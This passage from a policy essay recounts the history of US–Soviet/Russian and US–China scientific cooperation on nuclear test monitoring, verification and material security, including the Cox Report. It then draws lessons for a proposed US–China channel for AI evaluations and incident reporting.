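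Even if the law allowed countries to share all incident reports, suspicion would still be a problem. GitHub had little reason to think that AISI was lying about a test that went wrong. But malicious code sent by a Chinese government laboratory through fake accounts and an anonymity network would look like espionage, and the Americans might not believe a Chinese official who called it an accident. An incident channel would be most useful in such a case, because the Chinese government could report the accident before the Americans traced the attack to Beijing. Even then, the Americans would probably want to see the transcripts before accepting the explanation.

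## What scientific cooperation on nuclear arms control achieved under secrecy

American scientists worked on nuclear arms control with Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts for decades, and there is little public evidence that the joint programmes gave away warhead designs. Most of the work was on ways to check what another country was doing, which required fewer secrets than building weapons. Some programmes still ended for political reasons. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999, after a congressional report on Chinese espionage.

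| Programme | What the partners shared | What they withheld | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Seismic readings, later full recordings | Weapons information | Handed its system to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network |
| US–Soviet seismic stations, from 1986 | Recordings of earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests | Recordings of Soviet tests | Became a larger, government-funded network |
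| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Measurements of one explosion in each country, and the size of some past ones | Warhead designs | Finished as planned |
| US–Russian laboratory programme, from 1992 | Ways to guard and track nuclear material and warheads | Warhead designs | Shrank from 2005 and mostly stopped after 2014 |
| US–China laboratory exchange, 1994–1998 | Ways to guard nuclear material and control exports | Warhead designs and data on past tests | Cancelled after the Cox Report |
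| UK–Norway project, from 2007 | A measuring device and inspection procedures | All real warhead data | Grew into a four-country partnership |

### Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so countries can watch for secret tests with seismometers. Small explosions are hard to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes and mining blasts. Rivals could develop methods for doing this together by studying earthquakes, which nobody keeps secret.

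#### The Group of Scientific Experts

In July 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide monitoring system. The group's early sessions included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, India and both German states, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member. A Chinese scientist was attending by 1986.

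The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a few numbers about each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was mainly the recording itself, which a station would send only if somebody asked about a particular event. A government that distrusted the others could therefore start by sending numbers that revealed very little.

Three large trials followed, mostly using natural earthquakes. In the first, in 1984, participants exchanged Level I data over the World Meteorological Organization's communications network, which the Group of Scientific Experts had never used regularly before. The second, in 1991, added full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. According to the Group, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and China presented national research during this period. More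 than 50 countries took part in the third trial, which ran from 1995 to 2000 and catalogued 99,212 events.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running and inherited the software from the third trial. Ringdal (1996) largely credits the group for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods. As the group's scientific secretary, Ringdal was not a neutral source, but the handover of the software supports the claim.

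#### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private project moved much faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put jointly staffed seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. Cochran, the physicist who negotiated the agreement, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence in little more than a week. The first station opened in Kazakhstan on 9 July, and by the end of August three were running about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), the joint team's own account, lists the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation among the funders.

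The Soviet government did not let the stations record its tests. *Soviets to resume N-testing* (The Press, 1987) reported that Moscow ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment when it was about to resume testing in February 1987. Before each test, a military official flew in and sealed the instruments. Staff then had trouble getting back to restart them, so at first the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought the project could tolerate this because it was meant to show that seismometers could confirm the absence of secret tests. The shutdowns also gave the Americans advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had never provided before.

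American visa rules did more damage. NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites in Nevada. The Reagan administration limited their stay to seven days and barred them from the sites unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. They refused, so the two teams met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. The Soviet side had reportedly promised to admit the Americans even if Washington turned Soviet scientists away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*.

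The stations still helped with a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited explosions to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration had said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. But the rock under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger from a distance than one of the same size in Nevada. The Kazakh stations could measure this effect by recording American tests. A wave weakens as much travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way, and the US government knew how large its own explosions were. The scientists could therefore improve estimates of the size of Soviet tests without recording those tests.

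Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, conclude that Washington had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit on nuclear tests. Both work in Russian geophysics, and one of their institutes took part in the project. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found in 1988 that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, as Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*. By then the US government was paying for the American side of the work, and the partners had moved the stations to new sites in the Soviet Union and were adding more.

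#### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed to each measure one nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to settle the argument over verification that had held up ratification of the 1974 treaty. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had worked together. Ministers signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May, and the tests took place in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

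The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which measures the speed of the shock wave close to the explosion. President Reagan described it as effective and non-intrusive in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The Soviets preferred seismology. Practical cooperation went surprisingly well, and the Soviets even let the Americans use their own rig to drill a hole at the Kazakh site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

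The final rules allowed both methods, and the treaty was in force by the end of 1990. Each government had also told the other the size of five past tests. The US government kept these figures and the experiment's results classified, so the American public learned less than the Soviet government did. Cochran complained that this secrecy hampered independent research, although the Soviet government did not object to publication.

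Cochran also believed that the administration had promoted CORRTEX to distract Congress from a complete test ban. As evidence, he quoted Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that time spent on such experiments would make a complete ban easier to resist. So a joint experiment can succeed technically and still help a government avoid a stricter agreement.

### American and Russian weapons laboratories

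The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 gave these scientists a more urgent problem, because American officials feared that nuclear material might disappear from poorly guarded Russian sites. The two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect it, largely with American money. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, looks back on this work and on later contacts with China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

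In December 1994 the governments added an agreement on warhead safety and security. Under it, American scientists helped their Russian colleagues build a system that automatically tracked the location and condition of warheads. The Americans could warn that an idea was unlikely to work without describing what the United States did instead. Such hints were useful partly because the scientists already knew each other well.

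The warhead agreement lapsed in 2005, as costs rose and relations worsened. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on guarding nuclear material. No known leak of weapon designs caused either event.

### The US–China laboratory exchange

#### Early contacts

Hecker traces the exchange to a visit that Chinese physicists made to Los Alamos in 1978. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University, had little-known ties to China's nuclear weapons programme and spent years bringing the two sides together. In the early 1980s he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur test site, which no Westerner had seen before.

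Agnew's Chinese hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The US Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that the United States had shared basic designs for such locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. By 1994, Hecker and colleagues suspected that China had received help from Russia instead.

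#### The formal programme

The State Department approved a formal exchange with China in July 1994. The American participants came from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and a civilian institute also took part. Prindle, Sandia's project manager, writes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that officials from six US government bodies oversaw the work. Unlike the Russian programme, the exchange sent no money abroad.

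The main project was a mid-1998 demonstration in Beijing of how to protect a vault of nuclear material. China supplied the vault, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. At an earlier workshop, American scientists explained how they helped their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week.

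Both sides limited the cooperation. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording mining blasts in both countries to make test-ban monitoring more accurate. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal the size of past explosions. American officials restricted the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, although Hecker had wanted to add basic physics and weapons safety. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because of this tight control.

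Both sides remained guarded about their weapons despite friendly contact. In October 1994, China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge while his team was visiting the academy in Mianyang.

#### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China sensitive missile technology. In October the House widened the inquiry to possible spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a summary from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. In 1995 a Chinese informant had shown the CIA that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead.

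The committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a redacted version in May, concluding that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March, *The New York Times* had reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. The laboratory exchange ended in the aftermath, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

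#### Whether the concerns were justified

The committee had good reason to worry about security at the laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* reports that the committee found the Energy Department's counterintelligence completely inadequate. Lee had moved large amounts of restricted weapons data to an insecure computer and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling it. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and the judge who released him apologised. But even Hecker, who thinks the Cox Report did great harm, calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

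The evidence that the exchange itself leaked secrets is much weaker. The informant came forward in 1995 and the joint projects began in 1997, so those projects can't explain how China learned about the W-88, though something might have leaked during earlier visits. In their own assessment, published in April 1999, US intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but they could not tell how much this had helped compared with scientific contacts, published sources and China's own research.

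Scientists involved in the exchange defended it. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999), Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory insists that elaborate controls were in place from the start, contrary to the committee's suggestion that contacts were uncontrolled. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objects that the committee alleged losses without weighing them against the benefits of cooperation. Neither defender was neutral, since both had been involved in the exchange and Panofsky had long promoted scientific contact with China. Cox's office published a rebuttal of Panofsky's criticism, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists among its sources on the affair.

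Ending the exchange was a poor remedy for the problem the committee had found. Officials could have fixed careless data storage at Los Alamos while work on alarms and accounting continued in Beijing. The partners had begun planning to use these methods at a working Chinese fuel plant. Fifteen years later Hui Zhang, an expert on China's nuclear policy, was still calling for the exchange to resume with less sensitive work. Civilian cooperation did continue, and the two countries later opened a nuclear security centre in Beijing.

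A rule like the NSF's would have stopped the exchange even earlier if it had applied to the laboratories. The Commerce Department added the China Academy of Engineering Physics to its Entity List in June 1997, just as joint projects were starting. But the academy was valuable as a partner because it worked on nuclear weapons. According to Prindle, the US embassy considered the export control workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme.

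### Information barriers

Verifying disarmament is harder than monitoring tests because inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements can help, but detailed readings may reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* explains that the warhead's owner wants to protect the same information that the inspector may want to check.

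An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows only a yes-or-no result. For example, two countries might agree that a warhead must contain plutonium of a certain quality. A detector takes a full reading, and a computer inside a sealed case compares it with the agreed standard. The inspector sees a green light if it matches and a red light if it doesn't, but never sees the reading.

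Britain and Norway began to develop such a device in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the British could not show their partners how a warhead works. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

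Both sides also have to trust the device. The host may fear that it secretly stores the reading, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged the green light. Britain and Norway therefore designed simple equipment together, so that each understood how it worked. Partners can also build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart.

The project produced a working prototype, though no treaty has used it. Britain and Norway then joined the United States and Sweden in a wider partnership, which held an exercise in Britain in 2017. These countries were friendly, so their work is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals. The US–Russian programme is stronger evidence. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian specialists an information barrier that checked set properties of plutonium without revealing its exact composition,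 parts of which were secret under Russian law. For political reasons, the two countries did not go on to use it in an agreement.

Newer designs try to avoid recording the secret at all. They adapt zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) apply the idea to comparing a warhead with a trusted example. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, built a neutron imaging system on this principle. In a demonstration, it accepted a match and rejected a mismatch.

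A similar barrier could help with AI evaluations. A sealed computer could run a government's secret questions on a company's secret model and release only the result. This would work for a fixed test, such as whether the model refuses an agreed set of dangerous requests, but it would be nearly useless for red-teaming, which depends on seeing the model's answers.

### Accident notification agreements

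In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Neither side had to explain how its weapons worked. The agreement was useful because a government that sees an unexplained explosion may assume it is under attack.

A wider agreement followed the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, countries had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to warn any country that might be affected by a release of radiation and to say when, where and how the accident happened. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The reporting government may provide information in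 confidence.

The new US–China channel for AI incidents could copy this approach, but it would depend more on goodwill. A government gains little by hiding a large nuclear accident, because radiation crosses borders and reveals its source. If an AI agent attacks foreign computers, investigators may never learn who was running it, so a government would be more tempted to stay silent.

### How far the analogy holds

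Cooperation on nuclear arms control fits the Bucknall framework well because most of it concerned verification and shared procedures. Several differences between AI and nuclear weapons make some of these methods harder to apply to AI.

Governments owned the nuclear laboratories, test sites and weapons, so two of them could arrange the 1988 experiment by themselves. A joint AI test would also need the consent of companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, whose secrets have commercial as well as military value. One advantage of private control is that private groups can sometimes start before governments are ready, as NRDC did. AI companies and nonprofits have far more money than NRDC did, but they would still need visas and export licences.

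Warheads are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, seal them and follow them to dismantling. A company can copy an AI model in minutes, so deleting one copy in front of an inspector proves very little. The company could also submit a safe version for testing and then release a different one. A digital fingerprint can show that two model files are identical, but inspectors would also have to know which file the company's customers were using.

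A stolen AI model is in one respect more dangerous than a stolen warhead design, because anyone with enough computing power can run it at once, while a country that stole a warhead design still needed plutonium, factories and years of work. But many AI secrets lose their value within months as other developers catch up, whereas warhead designs stay sensitive for decades. Long delays to protect an AI technique may therefore achieve little.

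Political backing mattered more than the scientists' enthusiasm. The 1988 experiment had the support of both leaders. The US–China exchange had allies in the Energy Department but too few in Congress to survive a scandal, and its security controls did not persuade the Cox committee. An AI exchange might survive longer if outsiders whom Congress trusted reviewed its controls regularly, before anyone made an accusation.

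AI is progressing too fast for a 20-year effort like that of the Group of Scientific Experts, but joint work can start quickly. The first Kazakh station opened within two months of the agreement, and the first joint explosion took place less than three months after ministers signed. Both projects used existing methods to answer narrow questions. AI institutes also took this approach in the Network's 2024 exercise, which used a public model much as the seismologists used earthquakes.

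Some of the older methods need few changes. Partners can start with summary results and exchange fuller records later, as the seismologists did. They can also let each side refuse a request without leaving the programme. China refused to record mining blasts, but the vault demonstration in Beijing still took place two years later.
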